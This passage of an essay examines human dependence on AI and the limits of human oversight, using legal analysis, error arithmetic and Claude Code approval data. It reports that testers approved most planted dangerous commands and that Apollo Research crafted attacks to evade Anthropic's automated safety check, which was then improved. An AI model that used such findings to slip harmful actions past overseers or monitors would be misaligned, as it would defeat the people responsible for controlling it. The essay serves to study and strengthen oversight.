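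Habit can make even a short break from AI difficult to enforce. In an early pilot of the programming study, Shen and Tamkin found that 35 percent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In another pilot with stricter warnings, about 25 percent still did. These were paid online workers who may have wanted to finish quickly, so their behavior doesn't show that they were unable to work without it.

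Some of Claude's users seemed unable to stop using it. In the most serious cases, they asked whether to shower or eat first, said they couldn't think alone, and worried about running out of messages. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of reliance came from people whose other support had collapsed. For them, leaving the AI could mean having nobody to ask. The transcripts can't show whether these people turned to Claude because they were alone or withdrew from others because they had Claude.

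Sharma and colleagues also found users who had made the AI a romantic partner, with a name and an anniversary date, and who kept files to preserve its identity from one conversation to the next. If a survey taken at one time found that people with AI companions were lonelier than others, the cause would be just as uncertain. Companions might make people lonelier by taking up time they would have spent with friends, but lonely people might also be more likely to try one, and moving to a new city could lead to both. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people for months, or randomly give some of them a companion and later take it away.

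Close in-person friendships probably make it easier to leave a companion, but its memory can still lock the user in, as the novelist's assistant can, and losing the companion may also feel like the end of a relationship. People at work may have even less choice. A doctor whose hospital requires the program can refuse it only by finding another job.

### The case for leaning on machines

Many people would deny that depending on AI is a problem. Högberg (2026), in *Becoming human in the age of AI*, points out that the oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old and that humans can't survive without tools. A blind person's stick becomes part of how that person perceives the street. On this view, there has never been an independent human mind for AI to corrupt, and people will adapt to AI as they adapted to deserts and permafrost. Högberg says nobody can foresee the result and doesn't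 predict that it will be good.

Gutoreva and colleagues agree that earlier tools mostly reorganized people's thinking instead of weakening it. But they argue that generative AI can also take over the judgment people used to apply to their tools' results, because it can explain, weigh evidence and recommend an action. The history of tools is therefore good evidence that people can safely lose particular skills, but weaker evidence that they can safely stop using their own judgment.

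Delegation can also give people more choices. The implant lets a man hold conversations again, and an assistant that drafts a complaint lets a tenant challenge a landlord without paying a lawyer. Patients can benefit from a tool even if their doctors come to rely on it. In a Danish trial of 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1 percent of examinations with AI and 46.6 percent without. If the program is always on, a patient should prefer the doctor who finds more adenomas with it, even if another doctor would find more alone. But the Norwegian trial found no such benefit among experienced doctors, so hospitals can't assume that the gain will make up for any loss of unaided skill.

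Finally, people may not miss the skills they lose. Sharma and colleagues, despite their worries about authorship, don't consider navigators disempowered if they forget how to steer by the stars after getting GPS, because they can still see their situation accurately and go where they want. The evidence for this view is strongest where the tool is dependable, the user chooses the goal and someone can quickly check the result. It is weakest for beginners, who can't yet tell which skills they will need, and for personal decisions, where users may approve of advice that leads them away from their own values.

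The US Naval Academy dropped its training in celestial navigation when GPS seemed to have made it unnecessary, then brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. Few drivers need that skill, and teaching it to all of them would waste a great deal of time. But a navy that may have to do without satellites needs some officers who have already practiced navigating by the stars.

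## Oversight by people who are part of the system

A naval officer who can navigate by the stars can take over when a GPS receiver fails, and can also notice when a working receiver is wrong. A second receiver might not reveal the error, because an enemy's false signal would affect both. Overseeing AI likewise requires someone whose mistakes differ from the machine's, but years of working in a tightly coupled system may make a person's mistakes more like the machine's.

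### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux compare a human in the loop to a gate, which must open before anything comes out, and a human on the loop to a switch, which can change or stop a process that otherwise runs by itself. If a hospital's software can't send a report until a doctor signs it, the doctor is a gate, even if the doctor signs without reading it. If the software sends the report after ten minutes unless the doctor objects, the doctor is a switch.

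The same person can be both a gate and a switch. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver is a gate for lane changes, which the car makes only after the driver confirms them, and a switch for the route, which the car chooses unless the driver overrules it. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to step in, but the driver may be able to set the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control and think it may remain workable for AI agents that act too quickly for people to correct them along the way.

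According to Baum and Laux, an overseer must be systematically prepared, and must be in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene when necessary to substantially reduce its risks. A gate is therefore not enough for oversight, and a switch is enough only if the person holding it has been prepared to use it. A doctor who approves every report without thinking is a gate but not an overseer, whereas an attentive supervisor who lets a good report go out untouched is overseeing the system, because they would have stopped a bad one. The doctor who signs the reports can also oversee the program, but then has to keep the queue moving while questioning the program.

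The system can undermine an overseer's preparation. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who works with an early-warning program and whose judgment they call hybrid. The clinician can change which patients get attention first, adjust the program's alarm thresholds, or report a missed pattern to its maker, but the clinician's own sense of danger comes partly from the program.

Suppose the program was trained mostly on data from patients whose blood pressure fell before they collapsed. A patient who is deteriorating in some other way sets off no alert, and may not look sick to the clinician either. The clinician has the training and authority to intervene, but sees no reason to. Baum and Laux point out that effective oversight requires an assessment at least partly independent of the system. Relying on the program in this way erodes that independence.

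### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it with safeguards, or if the person consents. Taken literally, the article requires only a human approval step, so a bank might comply by having an employee click "approve" on every loan decision.

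Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is closer to requiring a prepared switch. It covers high-risk systems, which include software for sorting job applications, scoring credit and assisting robotic surgery, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. When a system identifies people remotely, for example from camera footage, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border authorities.

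Baum and Laux argue that a good switch under Article 14 may protect people better than the gate that Article 22 seems to demand. But the EU's Court of Justice has read Article 22 more strictly than its wording suggests (Laux and Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). In a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, the court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender's final decision depends decisively on the score, even if an employee has the power to decide otherwise. A bank could therefore satisfy Article 14 and still violate Article 22.

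Article 14 also requires makers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier consider this duty weak, because someone can be aware of a bias and still have it. The duty also falls on the maker, although the bias arises in the bank or hospital that uses the system. It is also hard to prove that the bias affected a decision, since a court would need to know what the decision would have been without it. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the law to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

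Article 14 doesn't apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the EU postponed the high-risk rules from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterward, and that a separate provision covers systems meant for public authorities. An AI system for reading scans that a private hospital buys in 2027 may therefore never have to comply with Article 14.

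### Counting the errors that get through

A simple calculation shows what a hospital loses when its overseers stop being independent. Suppose an AI program handles 10,000 cases and makes 500 errors. An independent checker who catches 80 percent of them misses 100. Now suppose the checker shares the program's mistake in half of the error cases and catches 80 percent of the rest. All 250 shared errors get through, along with 50 of the others, for a total of 300. In general,

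errors that get through = e[c + (1 − c)(1 − d)]

where e is the number of errors the AI makes, c is the share of them in which the checker makes the same mistake, and d is the share of the remaining errors that the checker catches.

More careful checking raises d, but even a checker who caught every unshared error would let the 250 shared ones through. A better program lowers e, but to let only 100 errors through with c at one half and d at 80 percent, it would have to cut its errors from 500 to about 167.

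A hospital could estimate c from old cases in which it knows the program was wrong. If doctors catch 80 percent of these errors when they work without the program and 40 percent when they work with it, then c is 1 − 0.4/0.8, or one half. This assumes the program doesn't also make doctors less attentive to the errors they don't share. If it does, the estimate will be too high, but the drop from 80 to 40 percent is just as serious.

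The formula leaves out the harm checkers do when they reject correct answers. If the independent checker overturned 2 percent of the program's 9,500 correct answers, that would add 190 errors, nearly twice as many as the checker missed. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore describe several standards of effective oversight. The most demanding is "synergy", in which people correct the AI's errors but rely on its good output, ideally until the pair outperforms either partner alone. Less demanding standards are to detect errors, or to take over only when the AI fails.

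### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described why machines are difficult to oversee. Engineers automate a task because they expect a machine to do it more reliably than a person, but then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The person gets less practice than before but has to handle the hardest situations.

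*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, which applies Bainbridge's argument to AI, cites a classic study in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Improving a program can make its overseer's job harder. If the program's errors fall from 500 to five in 10,000 cases, the overseer has one error to find every 2,000 cases on average, instead of one every 20.

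Taking over is also difficult for someone who hasn't been following the work. Drivers who use adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, can take longer to react to hazards. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines 747 relied on the autopilot during an engine failure. This contributed to the pilot's disorientation, and the aircraft plunged 30,000 feet. Airlines now routinely introduce faults in simulator training so that pilots practice diagnosing problems as well as flying by hand.

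Some aviation specialists suggested having computers monitor pilots instead of the other way around. A spell-checker already works this way, looking for mistakes in what a person writes. This keeps the person involved and their skills in practice, but it gives up most of the labor savings that automation was supposed to bring.

Automation bias was another lesson from aviation. Accident analyses found that some pilots had accepted the autopilot's output blindly, and that others had failed to act because the system hadn't alerted them. People with automation bias don't form a separate judgment, though they could. The clinician who overlooks a patient because no alarm sounded may have a different problem, which is that the program has already shaped the judgment they form. Both problems increase c. An interface that makes people think before they see the AI's answer can help with automation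 bias, but the clinician could think hard about the patient and still see nothing wrong.

People can also trust machines too little. Laux and Ruschemeier describe algorithm aversion, in which people trust an algorithm less than a human even after seeing that it is more accurate. They ask whether algorithm aversion and automation bias might cancel out, and conclude that researchers don't yet understand how such biases interact. Warning overseers about automation bias could therefore make some of them reject good advice.

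### How programmers supervise their agents

Some of the best recent evidence on oversight comes from coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code traditionally asked users to approve actions before it took them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. This high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

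Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study to see whether people notice harmful commands. During each session, the company replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, without running it. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

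The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most programmers. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who approved fastest, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. And Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Still, someone who caught three times as many dangerous commands as the average tester would have missed more than half of them.

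In the same data, people added little to the automated check. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89 to 89.6 percent. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers rejected only six of those, or 5 percent, compared with about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognize as dangerous, so a person can share some of a machine's mistakes without having been influenced by it.

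In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, an automated check approves or blocks actions in place of the user. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

People are much more critical of plans than of single commands. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Many of these users may simply prefer another approach rather than have noticed a danger. But the rejections suggest that people oversee AI better when they review a few substantial decisions instead of hundreds of small ones.

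Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the period from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

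That is plausible, but we can't tell from a count of interruptions how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. In a large sample, 32 percent provided missing context or corrections, and 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Each question briefly makes the user a gate again, but Claude asks only when it recognizes that it is unsure.

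### Loosening the checks in stages

An overseer can also move on a fixed schedule from approving every decision in advance to checking a sample afterward. Suppose a state allows an AI program to prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit but requires a physician to supervise it. The program can choose only from a short list of creams, which is a form of anticipatory control. The physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the program's decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

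| Stage | What the physician can catch | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Patients 1 to 100 | A wrong prescription before the patient gets it | Errors too rare to show up in 100 patients |
| Patients 101 to 500 | A wrong prescription in time to contact the patient and correct the program | Harm that occurs before the review |
| After patient 500 | Common errors and gradual changes in the program's performance | Most individual errors |

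An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and a 39 percent chance of appearing among the first 500, so it will probably first appear when the physician is checking only samples. If the program then writes 200 prescriptions a week and the physician checks 20, each error has a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample. On average, ten patients will have received the same kind of wrong prescription by the time the physician sees one.

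The errors a physician can catch also depend on the information the physician sees. For example, pregnancy rules out some acne creams. If the program fails to ask whether a patient is pregnant, a physician who reads only the program's notes could approve the prescription at any stage without noticing the omission. Calling a few patients each week would give the physician some information that hadn't come through the program.

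Acne creams are a sensible place to test this schedule, since a mistake rarely causes serious harm and the patient can stop using the cream. Blood thinners would be a much worse choice, because a wrong dose can kill someone within days, possibly before the review takes place.

### The case for a close overseer

An overseer who stays far from the work can also miss things. Solé and colleagues argue that tight integration shortens feedback loops, so corrections take effect sooner as long as the person keeps control. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner whose images cause its AI program to misread ten scans a day. A doctor who works with the program all day might notice on the second day, after about 20 misread scans, while an auditor who checks the records monthly might not notice until there were 300.

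Familiarity with a system can also help people oversee it. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* recommends keeping people engaged in the work, partly because continuous interaction teaches them how a system behaves. The experienced Claude Code users who interrupted more often may have learned to recognize when the agent was going wrong.

In the formula, familiarity increases d and dependence increases c. Suppose close work with the program raises d from 80 to 95 percent. If c is 10 percent, about 73 of the 500 errors get through, fewer than the 100 that the independent checker missed. If c is 50 percent, about 263 get through. The close overseer does better than the independent checker only if c is below 1 − 0.80/0.95, or about 16 percent. Tight coupling can therefore improve oversight, but a fairly small amount of shared error cancels the benefit. Solé and colleagues don't measure either effect,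 so a hospital would have to measure for itself which is larger.

### Layers and benchmarks

A hospital can use both close and distant overseers. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight and illustrate them with a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans. In real time, a radiologist corrects errors in individual reports. Over days or weeks, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and safety officers watch for a gradual decline in the program's accuracy. A compliance officer makes sure the hospital meets its legal obligations and can order the program to be retrained if patient reports reveal a problem.

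The slower layers can find problems that no single case reveals. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, hiring software selects four of ten male applicants and three of ten female applicants for interviews. Each rejection might look reasonable to the person who reviews it, but the women's selection rate is 75 percent of the men's, which is below the 80 percent minimum that the software's maker set. With so few applicants, the difference could easily be chance, so a reviewer would need to look at many more decisions.

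Another layer of checkers helps much less if they share the same mistakes. The checker who shared half of the program's mistakes missed 300 errors, including all 250 of the shared ones. A second checker who independently catches 80 percent of those 300 errors leaves 60. A second checker who shares the same 250 mistakes can catch only 40 of the other 50, which leaves 260. The hospital should therefore look for a second checker who learned to read scans without the program, though such people may become hard to find.

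Overseers also need the power to act. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed system can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility for preventing harm but no real ability to prevent it. Even people who notice a problem may hesitate to challenge a superior. When two jumbo jets collided at Tenerife in 1977, in the deadliest accident in aviation history, investigators cited the reluctance of one plane's junior crew to question their captain. A safety officer who would have to persuade the hospital's director before switching off a popular program might hesitate too.

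Baum and Laux also suggest showing people where their judgments differ from independent benchmarks. An intensive-care unit could review every patient who collapsed without an alert and check whether the clinician had been worried. A hospital could add old scans whose biopsy results are known to the daily queue, much as airlines put faults into simulators. These scans would reveal errors the doctors and the program share, and give the doctors more errors to find.

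Outsiders can supply benchmarks as well. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks to get past Anthropic's automated check and shared some so that Anthropic could improve it. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Such tests may become more important because, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, AI systems' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

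Some decisions have no benchmark to check them against. A biopsy can show whether a shadow on a scan was a tumor, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that only another legal procedure can establish whether a court decided correctly. If a judge made a mistake by relying on a computer's risk score, appeal judges who see the same score may repeat it. Their review would be more independent if they formed their own view of the case before seeing the score.
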